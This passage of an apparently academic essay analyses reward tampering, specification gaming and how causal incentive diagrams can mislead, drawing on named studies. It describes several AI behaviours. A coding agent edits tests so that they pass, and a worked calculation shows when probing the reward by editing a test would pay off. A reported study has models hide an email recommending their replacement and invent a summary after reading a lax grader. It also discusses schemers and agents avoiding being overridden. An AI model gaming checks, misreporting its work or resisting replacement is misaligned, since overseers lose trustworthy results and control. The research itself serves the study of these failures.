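- Kludges pursue a collection of proxies that worked in training, such as hardcoding test cases or flattering the user.

If one behaviour is best at getting selected, all three kinds of pattern will produce it in training, including any reward hacking that helps, but they can behave very differently afterwards. Suppose training has produced three switch-pressers, one of each kind, and the designer replaces the switch with a settings page that needs a password. A fitness-seeker that wants reward would have a reason to look for the password. A kludge might go to where the switch used to be. A schemer might leave the page alone if that helped it to gain power later.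 The signature table classifies the training behaviour of all three as tampering, but it does not predict how each will respond to the new page.

The post warns that the selection model leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant influence on its motivations. It also predicts that cultural processes will shape those motivations once AI systems can communicate, remember and control their own learning more effectively. The combined graph also omits both influences. To include them, it would need an arrow from what an agent writes or remembers to how it later acts, and this arrow would remain after training ends.

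## Assumptions under which a diagram gives the wrong answer

A diagram with the right variables and arrows can still lead its reader to a false conclusion about incentives. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, describes two such cases and then sets out the conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on the graph.

### Clicks predicted by a user model

The first case is a proposed repair to the content recommender, which can gain clicks by changing its users' opinions. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, suggests rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks rather than actual ones, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user. In the new diagram, the post still affects the user's opinion, but the utility depends only on the post and the model's description of the original user. No directed path runs from the post through the influenced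 opinion to the utility, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on that opinion.

Suppose the designers fit the predictor to the clicks of past users who saw both kinds of post. In the invented recommender, users labelled "moderate" click on 71.2% of political posts and 50% of apolitical ones, and the predictor learns these figures. The system therefore shows these users political posts, as it did when its reward was the clicks themselves.

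If political posts had not polarised anyone, only 28% of the same users would have clicked on them. The predictor would have learned that rate, and the system would have shown apolitical posts. So the policy depends on how posts change people's opinions. In the mechanised graph, this dependence is the path $\tilde O \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$, from the way opinions form, through the way predicted clicks depend on posts, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this path as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way.

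The theorem behind the criterion is still true. If no post could polarise a particular user, the predictor would have no information about this, so the system would show that user political posts and get the same reward as for anyone else. The system therefore gains nothing by changing a particular person's opinion. But it chooses polarising posts because they polarised people in the past, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

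Everitt and colleagues warned in their text that the predictor must estimate whether the user would click with their original opinions, not opinions changed by earlier posts. In the example, it should predict 28%. They suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. This removes the effect of earlier posts, but the prediction still includes any change of mind that a post causes before its reader decides whether to click. The diagram looks the same whether or not the predictor meets the requirement to use the original opinions.

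Carey's thesis, which contains an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, replaces the user model and instead bases the reward on the clicks that the user would give if they had seen only inert content that did not change their preferences. This makes the design a path-specific objective. Nobody can observe these clicks, because real users act on their actual opinions. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who infer such clicks, under certain assumptions, from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction.

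A system with a learned user model can also avoid this dependence. Roman Leventov, commenting on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, points out that the designers could use a fixed formula to compute predicted clicks from how strongly the user prefers the content. People's reactions to posts would then not affect the formula, but the designers would have to get it right without fitting it to clicks.

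### The critic without the actor

Kenton and colleagues attribute the second case to Paul Christiano, who questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in a private communication in 2019. The case is actor-critic learning in a one-step task. The critic estimates the reward from each possible action, and $Q$ is the list of these estimates. The actor chooses an action $A$, which changes the state $S$, and $S$ determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate is right.

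A modeller might reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from $Q$ to $W$, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on either, even though the system as a whole tries to influence both.

An actor and a critic can together seek reward even though neither does so by itself. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right a reward of 3. The critic learns these values and the actor goes right. If the designer swaps the rewards and retrains the system, the actor goes left. The critic's utility is 0 in both cases because its estimates are correct, and it would also be 0 if both actions brought a reward of 1. Its utility depends on how accurately it predicts the reward, not on how high the reward is. The actor's utility is higher when the critic's estimate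 is higher, and if the critic's rule were held fixed, a change in how actions lead to states would not alter the actor's choice.

The procedure for discovering agents labels $Q$ and $A$ as decisions belonging to two different agents. This diagram is correct, but the incentive criterion covers only one agent, and if we applied it to each agent separately, we would again find no incentive on the state. Kenton and colleagues say the field needs a concept for several agents that captures the joint influence of actor and critic. A coarser diagram with one agent and fewer variables correctly shows an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward. Leventov also prefers a single agent, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism for that agent's decision.

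The mistake would matter in the grid with the modifiable reward program. An actor-critic system would learn that stepping on the diamond tile leads to a reward of 3 per step. The critic does well because this estimate is accurate, and the actor steps on the tile. A designer using the critic-only diagram would have concluded that the system had no incentive to tamper.

### A condition on the mechanisms

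Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. The recommender violates this condition because its click predictor depends on how people form opinions. The critic-only diagram also violates it, because it treats the actor as an ordinary variable even though the actor's mechanism depends on the critic's.

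A designer can break the condition without drawing the diagram wrongly. The arrow $\tilde O \to \tilde U$ is not terminal, since $\tilde U$ would respond to $\tilde O$ whether or not clicks affected anything further. The discovery procedure therefore doesn't label predicted clicks as a decision, and the arrow is lost in the conversion to an ordinary influence diagram.

The condition is a form of the independence of causal mechanisms, a common assumption in machine learning. It holds that changing one mechanism does not affect the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Kenton and colleagues show that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule and any mechanism relevant to the agent's choice of rule. They give sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents in training as likely examples. They still consider the condition often reasonable,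 and leave a version of the criteria for dependent mechanisms to future work.

For a language model trained with a reward model, the condition usually fails. Say raters approve a confident wrong answer 75% of the time, because it convinces them, and a cautious right answer 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their ratings scores the answers 0.75 and 0.60, and training pushes the language model towards the wrong one. The reward model's only input is the text, so no path leads from the answer through a reader's beliefs to the reward, and the criterion rules out an incentive to influence those beliefs. But the policy still depends on what convinces people, just as the recommender's policy depends on what polarises them. If the raters had looked everything up, the scores would have favoured the right answer.

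Everitt and colleagues note that the arrows of a diagram often follow directly from how the designers built the system. That is true here, and it is why the diagram is misleading. The designers can be certain that the reward model takes only text as input, but they can't infer from this where its scores came from.

If a laboratory refits the reward model to ratings of the language model's latest answers, the policy and the reward model's mechanism affect each other. Mechanised graphs allow such cycles, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains. But Kenton and colleagues assume that the causal model has exactly one solution after every intervention. Repeated refitting could violate this assumption by having more than one stable outcome, for example if raters who have seen many confident answers come to expect them.

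A hand-written reward program meets the condition more easily, at least within one training run. It may not meet it over a longer period, because engineers who patch the program whenever they notice an exploit make it depend on the policy.

### Optimal play after every change

The proof that the discovery procedure recovers the right diagram relies on further assumptions, including that every agent maximises its expected utility in every decision context, however the experimenter has changed the mechanisms. This excludes agents that learn slowly or settle for a policy that is good but not optimal.

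Reinforcement learning on a language model does not reliably find the best behaviour for a given reward, because it strengthens outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally. If a change to the reward makes some very rare behaviour the best one, training may never find it. The policy then stays the same, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't depend on the part of the reward that changed.

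The assumption covers "every decision context", including contexts that never occur in training. It therefore excludes goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, where the agent was far from optimal when the coin was in the middle of a level. A designer can't use the procedure to check whether a policy has learned the intended goal, because the proof assumes that the policy acts optimally for its utility everywhere.

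The rationality relations of Hammond and colleagues let modellers replace the assumption, and the arrows between mechanisms then depend on the relation they pick. For a language model, that relation would need to describe what training produces, including its failures to explore.

Some uses of the procedure need less. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which it will still find a decision, although it may also label other variables as decisions by mistake:

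- The model includes the decision's utility, or a variable on the path to it.
- That variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour.
- The experimenter can make some change that alters the agent's best policy.
- The agent can respond to that change.

A language model that has trained long enough on a strong reward could plausibly meet all of these.

A related assumption is that agents with several equally good rules always break the tie in the same way, which excludes arbitrary changes of policy. Two training runs with the same reward but different random seeds can produce different policies with the same score, so an experimenter who changes something irrelevant and retrains the model may see a new policy and draw a false arrow. Several runs under each condition would show how much the policy varies by chance, but would require more training.

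### Informing the agent and setting the variables

The agent must be able to learn about each change. An experimenter can retrain a language model under the new conditions or describe them in its prompt. Prompting is easier, but if the model's behaviour stays the same, the experimenter can't tell whether the model has no reason to adapt or doesn't treat the description as true.

Retraining avoids that problem but takes a lot of computation. The basic procedure tests every ordered pair of variables under every setting of the rest. The mouse-on-the-ice example has six variables, counting its three mechanisms. Even if each had only two possible values, the procedure would need up to 480 comparisons (30 pairs times 16 settings) before the tests for terminal arrows. Faster methods exist, and a modeller can also reduce the number of tests by merging variables. Kenton expects that merging could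 change how many agents a system contains, as in the actor-critic case, but not whether it contains any, though he says he has no results on this yet.

Kenton and colleagues also require a clear procedure for measuring and setting each variable, including each mechanism. Engineers can measure and set a reward program. They can estimate a language model's decision rule from its answers to many prompts, but they can't test every prompt. They can't set the way people form opinions. Leventov argues that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it and people observe it only through its variable. This seems too strong for the recommender. Its designers could fit predictors in two countries where political posts have different effects and compare the resulting policies. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because the countries would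 differ in other ways too.

The proof also requires that the experimenter be able to make each variable any deterministic function of its causes, for example so that one path copies the agent's choice to its utility while everything else ignores that choice. The proof therefore does not cover systems with parts that nobody can change in this way. A laboratory can replace a reward model with any function of the text, but it cannot make human raters respond in any way it likes. It could use simulated raters, but it would then learn how the policy adapts to the simulation rather than to human raters.

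Even with full control over the mechanisms, experiments could not measure some quantities, such as the nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. No experiment can test both kinds of post on the same user when each must be the only post that user sees. Carey points out that the graph can rule out the incentive without this measurement, but that measuring the incentive's strength requires extra independence assumptions or a different definition.

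### Intervening on the designer's objective

The designer's objective, $\Theta_*$, is the hardest variable to set. An engineer who edits the reward program changes $\Theta_1$, not $\Theta_*$. To change $\Theta_*$, an experimenter would have to make the designer want something else, then let the designer write a program and train an agent.

A practical version might give half of a group of engineers a written brief asking for diamonds in the goal area, and the other half a brief asking for rocks. Each engineer would write a reward program and train an agent. If the two groups' agents behaved differently, there would be a causal path from brief to policy. But a brief is already a partial specification. In the Lego task, the failure came from a difference between what the designers wanted and the formula they wrote. This experiment would leave out any part of the objective that nobody had put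 into words.

Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. The intended reward $R^*_t$ does not meet this condition because it is defined as $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. If the goal area contains one diamond and the designer values diamonds at 1, setting the intended reward to 5 contradicts the definition. The arrows into this node are part of that definition, so no experiment could discover them.

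### One utility for each agent

The remaining assumption is that experimenters can tell agents apart by their utilities. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utility, and no two agents may share the same utility.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as the assistance game, breaks the rule that no two agents share a utility, because the person and the robot maximise the same one. Kenton and colleagues find that their procedure draws the mechanisms of this game correctly but assigns all the decisions to a single agent.

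Suppose a person wants either coffee or tea and can communicate with a robot only by pressing a red or a blue button. The robot sees which button was pressed and brings a drink, and both get a reward of 1 if it is the right one. The person should press whichever button makes the robot bring the drink they want, so their best rule depends on the robot's rule. The robot's best rule depends on the person's in the same way, so the mechanised graph has arrows in both directions between the two decision rules.

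Kenton and colleagues suggest using sufficient recall to separate the agents. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision rules form no cycle. The person and the robot each have it, but a single agent making both decisions would not. That agent would be like someone who presses a button for coffee and then forgets what they wanted. However, the same test could wrongly split one forgetful agent into two.

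The problem of merging separate agents does not arise in reinforcement learning with one language model and one reward. It would arise with two different models trained on a shared team reward, or in a diagram that gives an assistant and its user the same utility. If the procedure merged the assistant with its user, the assistant's influence on the user's choices would look like an agent planning its own next step, and a designer could not ask whether that influence was manipulation.

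The procedure also fails if an agent's decision affects its utility only through another agent's choice of policy. In the paper's example, each of two agents affects the other's utility. The first agent's decision has no directed path to that agent's utility, so the procedure labels both as chance variables. But the first agent's decision rule can still influence the second agent's rule and, through it, the first agent's utility. Kenton and colleagues define optimal play so that an agent cannot plan to use this path, and they ask which agents would learn to use it.

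This could matter for a language model that has come to value wide deployment. If its developers use its general record to decide how widely to deploy it, but the diagram shows only its answer to one request, the diagram has no path from that answer to deployment. The model might behave well to keep its record good, but the procedure could label that behaviour as chance.

### Replies and later versions

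Kenton and colleagues have since been more explicit about these limits. The abstract of the 2022 preprint presents an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data, and *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

In the discussion of their forum post, they also answer the objection that real systems do not come divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. An appendix to the paper shows how to derive the division from a game in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and gets a reward. The agent's policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one. If we remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow remains from the reward's mechanism to the policy. Leventov objects that an agent capable of reflection can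 change its policy after a single event, so its mechanisms may not stay fixed within a round. A language model that keeps notes between tasks fits this description.

The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues avoids two of the assumptions, since it requires neither optimal play nor retraining.

In the forum discussion, a co-author first wrote that it is almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist. When a commenter pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems, the co-author conceded that this was slightly too strong, and replied that the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle. This reply is convincing for the recommender, where asking what the predictor would have learned if people had reacted differently was enough to find the mistake, without experimenting on users. It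 is less convincing for a trained language model, because working out how its policy would adapt to a new reward requires knowing what training would produce.

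## How the label depends on where the reward process ends

Whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of the world is defined as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. If a modeller treats the parameter tiles in their grid as ordinary floor that affects the score, the optimal agent takes the same steps, but those steps no longer count as tampering.

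The modeller's choice of variables also affects the other labels in a diagram, including which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility.

### Adding and leaving out variables

In the mouse example of Kenton and colleagues, the procedure for discovering agents labels the cheese as the utility and the mouse's position as a chance variable. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure gives a different result:

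1. The experimenter records only the mouse's choice and its position. The cheese is still on the right in 90% of trials, but it is now part of the background.
2. The mouse still learns to go the other way if the experimenter makes the ice slippery enough, so there is an edge from the position's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule, as there was before.
3. To find out whether this edge is terminal, the experimenter has to stop the position from affecting its children. It has no children in this model, so there is nothing to stop, and the mouse still responds to the ice.
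4. If the position no longer depended on the mouse's choice, the mouse would have no reason to respond. The edge therefore meets both conditions for being terminal, and the procedure labels the position as the utility.

The mouse now appears to want to be on the right. This description predicts its behaviour well until someone moves the cheese. The mouse then appears to have changed its goal. In the model that includes the cheese, the mouse's goal stays the same and only the cheese's mechanism changes.

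Adding a variable can have the opposite effect. Suppose the mouse wants cheese only because it relieves hunger, and would ignore cheese that didn't. If the modeller adds hunger to the graph, hunger becomes the utility and the cheese becomes a chance variable. The procedure does not determine when to stop adding variables.

The decision label can also move to a different variable. Kenton and colleagues analyse a model by Langlois and Everitt in which a person can override an agent's choices. The model has one variable for the agent's choice and another for the action that takes place, and the procedure correctly labels the choice as the decision. But if the modeller records only the action that takes place, the procedure labels that action as the decision, because the rule that determines it adapts to the agent's reward. The diagram then treats the person's overrides as part of the agent's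 behaviour, so a designer could not use it to ask whether the agent has a reason to avoid being overridden.

### One edit to a test, drawn three times

Suppose a coding agent is working on a program with a bug that makes it fail one of its tests. The agent gets a reward of 10 if all the tests pass, minus the effort it spends. It can repair the program, which takes 4 units of effort, or change the test to accept the program's wrong output, which takes 1 unit. The agent changes the test and gets 9 instead of 6. The bug is still there, so the intended reward is 0. The numbers and the three drawings below are invented.

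If the tests count as part of the environment, the state is everything in the agent's working folder, including the program $c$ and the tests $T$. The reward function is a short script that runs whatever tests are in the folder and returns 10 if they all pass. Editing the tests changes the state, but the script and the way it reads the folder stay the same. The edit is therefore gaming, and the designer's mistake was to write a script that accepts any tests in the folder.

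**Tests as the reward function.** The state is the program alone, and the tests are the current setting of the reward function, $\Theta_t = T_t$. The edit changes $\Theta_{t+1}$. If the designer's conditions rule out editing the tests, the agent has tampered with its reward function. The reward is the same number as in the environment drawing, because both drawings use the same calculation:

$$R(S_t) \text{ with } S_t = (c_t, T_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R(c_t;\Theta_t) \text{ with } \Theta_t = T_t.$$

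The only difference is whether the tests are something that the reward function evaluates or part of the function itself.

**Tests as input to a human judge.** A person reads a report of the test results and approves the program if everything passed. The reward function is now the person's standard for approval, which the agent does not change. The tests are the parameter $\Theta^O_t$, which determines how the report depends on the program. Before the edit, a correct program would have produced a clean report and the buggy one did not. The edit reversed these results by changing $\Theta^O_t$, so it is input tampering.

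The table also shows what the agent would get under current-reward-function optimisation, in which it uses its present reward function to judge the future.

| Role of the tests | What the edit changes | Label | Payoff from editing the test | Payoff from repairing the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | The state | Gaming | 9 | 6 |
| Reward function | $\Theta_{t+1}$ | Reward function tampering | $-1$ | 6 |
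| Input to a human judge | $\Theta^O_{t+1}$ | Input tampering | 9 | 6 |

The agent has a reason to repair the program only if the tests are the reward function. It then judges future outcomes by the original tests, which the buggy program fails whatever the agent does to the copy in its folder. If the designer instead preserves the script, the agent expects the script to run the edited tests. If the designer preserves the person's standard, the agent expects the person to read a misleading report.

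So once the designer builds a remedy around the boundary, where it is drawn affects the system as well as the description. For example, an agent that plans with a saved copy of the tests is a different system from one that plans with a saved copy of the script.

### What an agent can learn about its reward

An agent that learns its goal from rewards has a similar problem, because it has to work out what the rewards are for. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Suppose we send it a large reward to show that we are satisfied with something about the world. The agent might conclude that we were satisfied by sending the reward itself, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute this. The agent would then have a reason to take control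 of how it gets its reward.

In the coding example, the agent might consider two hypotheses. One is that it gets reward when the program works, and the other is that it gets reward when the tests pass. If the tests are accurate and nobody has edited them, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probabilities where they started:

$$\frac{P(\text{tests}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{program}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{tests})}{P(\text{program})}.$$

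The agent could find out which is right by editing a test. Suppose it gives the "tests" hypothesis a probability of 10% and expects to do $N$ similar tasks. If that hypothesis is right, editing gains 3 on every task. If it is wrong, the agent gets $-1$ instead of 6 on one task, then goes back to repairing programs. The experiment is worthwhile if

$$0.1 \times 3N > 0.9 \times 7,$$

which means that $N$ must be more than 21. An agent with only one task would not try it. Myopia is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss, along with imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, risk aversion and quantilisation (choosing at random among the better actions that a person might take). They have concerns about all of them.

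A designer could try to give the agent better evidence, for example by keeping a second set of tests elsewhere and withholding the reward if the program fails them. This would refute the hypothesis that the agent gets reward whenever the tests in its folder pass. But the agent could then consider the hypothesis that it gets reward whenever the second set passes. The designer would need another check to refute that, and each check moves the end of the reward process further away.

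However, an agent may think a hypothesis is very unlikely even if it can't refute it. If the "tests" hypothesis had a probability of 0.1%, the agent would need more than 2,331 tasks to make the experiment worthwhile. The conclusion depends on the agent's initial beliefs and how far ahead it plans. Cohen and colleagues present their argument as following from "a few assumptions".

Another difficulty is that a trained policy may not be trying to work out its goal. As far as anyone knows, the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level without considering why its designers had rewarded it. In a forum comment, Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents would probably have to test several models of what leads to reinforcement, or they would fail at certain tasks. This is a reasonable expectation for an agent that has to adapt to unfamiliar rewards, but less so for a policy that got a fixed goal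 from training, because such a policy could understand exactly how its reward works and have no interest in it.

### Where the agent ends

The boundary of the reward process also depends on the boundary of the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that people often consider the reward process part of the agent. One of their examples of wireheading is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre, and did so even when it meant forgetting to eat and sleep. The reward process the rats changed was inside the agent if the agent is the whole rat, but outside it if the agent is only the part of the brain that chooses actions.

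Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can decide whether something is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that we make beforehand. They start from an account by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts to pursue them. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice:

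- **Boundary.** Suppose a learning algorithm uses a neural network to process its observations. We could count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and important quantities such as the optimal policy can differ between the two.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables we include. Here they cite Kenton and colleagues, who say that their own method is relative to this choice.
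- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. More generally, any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so we need some further principle to identify meaningful goals.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy chooses different actions for different inputs, but always the same action for the same input. Whether we call it adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count.

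Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because two frames can disagree without being equally good. For example, a designer who leaves the actor out of an actor-critic diagram would wrongly predict that the system has no incentive to influence its reward. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

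They also leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof of their claim, to future work. In physics, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but we can convert one measurement into the other, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Their account gives no such rules for agency. In the coding example, the agent would have got no reward if it had done nothing, and that fact doesn't depend on the drawing.

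### Gaming after training has ended

So far, the reward process has been something that trains or directs the agent. After training, a model's weights are usually frozen and no reward updates them, but people still say that it games its tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define specification gaming as an action that scores highly according to an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. The function need not be one that trained the model. In one setting, the model reads that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will probably score highly.

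The researchers built eight settings, three of them coding tasks. The table shows how four of them fit the tampering model.

| Setting | Behaviour that the study counts as gaming | Label in the tampering model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problem with one incorrect test | Passing every test, including the incorrect one | Gaming, because the test was wrong before the model acted |
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones | Input tampering, if the ratings should reflect all customers |
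| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | Gaming if the sales record is part of the environment, input tampering if it is the input to the score |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different assistant | Similar to avoiding a correction, if replacing the assistant counts as one |

For the email assistant, the researchers compared how often the model hid this email with how often it hid a similar one about replacing the user's Slack assistant. The difference is evidence that the model responded to the threat to itself and not just to an unwanted advertisement. The customer service comparison is less clear, because a model might withhold the rating link from a hostile customer either to protect its score or to avoid annoying them further.

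All the frontier models tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Giving a model a way to abandon the task, or telling it not to exploit specific features of the environment, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The models also gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model gamed less with more effort in at least one setting.

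The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for a pair in which the earlier model had already learned from examples of reasoning. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect ability, since the earlier models struggled more with the more complicated tasks and so could have had no opportunity to cheat.

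These results don't show which link in the causal graph failed. If the tests in training were flawed, the models may have learned to exploit such tests because training rewarded it. If the tests were accurate, the models may have learned the goal of satisfying whatever check they face, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues allow for both explanations, suggesting that the models either gamed similar tasks in training or generalised from harmless reasoning. A modeller who treats the evaluation function in deployment as the reward process would call the behaviour gaming in either case.

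In one run of a data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that one was missing. It read the scoring file, which checked only the format of the answers, and then invented a summary in that format. In causal terms, reading the file gave the agent information about its reward function. This is not tampering, because it leaves the reward process unchanged, and it is not gaming by itself, since an honest agent might also read the file to find out what format to use. The study counts the invented summary as gaming, whether or not the model reads the scoring file first.

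### Other boundaries between the categories

Researchers who don't use causal models draw the boundary in other ways. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They divide reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints. A designer usually has to change the reward to fix the first kind and the environment to fix the second. But they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

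The racing boat that went round in circles for points, and scored 20% more on average than human players, illustrates the difficulty. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flawed score, but they also think the boat probably wouldn't have circled on a slightly different course, so a designer could have fixed either the score or the course. Similarly, agents in a *StarCraft II* battle were rewarded for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and attacked them again. A designer could stop rewarding shield damage or stop the shields from regenerating.

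In another case, a robot had to grasp objects while a person judged its success from a single camera view. It learned to put its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues list this among exploits of reward and score functions. In the tampering model, it is closer to input tampering, because the claw's position misled the judge. To address this, the researchers who trained the robot added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This changed the information available to the judge, but not what was being judged.

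It can also be unclear whether another agent is part of the reward process. In PAIRED, one system designs levels for two players and is rewarded for the difference between their scores. One player serves as the benchmark, with its score standing in for the best possible result, so the difference estimates the other player's regret. In a test with a simulated robot, the designing system seemed to make the task easier for the benchmark player and harder for the other. This is gaming if the benchmark player is part of the environment, but interference with the measurement if that player's score is part of how the method measures regret. The researchers didn't fully determine how the system told the players apart.

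These differences matter when people combine results. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* puts a study of gaming by reasoning models under the same heading, "Reward hacking", as the study in which Denison and colleagues trained models on increasingly gameable tasks. It finds weak positive evidence in both studies, but lists as a critical limitation that they measure related but distinct phenomena.

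### Settling the boundary in advance

One reply is that the designer can settle the label by stating the boundary and the intended-RF conditions before the agent starts. For the coding agent, the designer might say that the existing tests are part of the reward function, and that the agent may not change them but may add others. The edit is then reward function tampering, and nobody has to choose between the three drawings. The agent may still write temporary tests for its own use and change those freely.

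This works well when the designer has anticipated the relevant behaviour. But Everitt and colleagues let the user assume the conditions implicitly, and an implicit condition may become clear only after something has gone wrong. The designer could then draw the boundary of the reward process around whatever the agent changed. Developers and users may also want different things. A user who asks a coding agent to get the tests to pass by any means has permitted an edit that its developers may have meant to forbid.

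A condition can also rule out a helpful action. In the programming problem with an incorrect test, an agent that corrected the test would break a rule against editing tests, and one that wrote code to pass the incorrect test would be gaming. That leaves submitting no code or reporting the problem. The researchers let the models abandon the task for this reason, but the designer of a real system may not know that a test is wrong and may not have given the agent a way to abandon the task.

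### Listing the incentives instead

Another reply is that the label matters less than what the agent has a reason to influence. In all three diagrams of the coding agent, a directed path runs from its action through the tests to its reward. Each graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the tests, so a designer can see the risk without deciding what to call it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides some support for this view. A robot is meant to carry dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty. The robot can raise this count without doing the task by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. Osei calls both specification gaming. In the tampering model, covering the dirt is arguably input tampering, because the sensor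 can no longer detect dirt that is still there, whereas keeping the dirt is gaming, because the sensor correctly registers that the cell is clean.

Osei's remedy doesn't depend on the distinction. It counts each piece of dirt that the robot covers, or is still carrying at the end, as a cost of 1. The total increase in the sensor's count, $P$, the number of pieces delivered, $D$, and the total cost, $C$, then satisfy

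$$P = D + C.$$

In the final test, the ordinary agent covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, so $2 = 0 + 2$. An agent trained with a penalty for these costs delivered two pieces, covered none and was left carrying one, so $3 = 2 + 1$. But Osei tested the agents on only one layout and also gave the second agent examples of honest deliveries. The equation holds because the environment allows only two ways to cheat and the cost counts both.

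In larger environments, a modeller can miss incentives by leaving out variables or combining them. If one node represents everything in the coding agent's folder, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the folder, but an honest agent would have the same incentive because it also has to change the program. The modeller has to give the tests their own node to find the incentive to edit them. The label still matters for choosing a remedy, because keeping the grading script unchanged would not remove the incentive to edit the tests.
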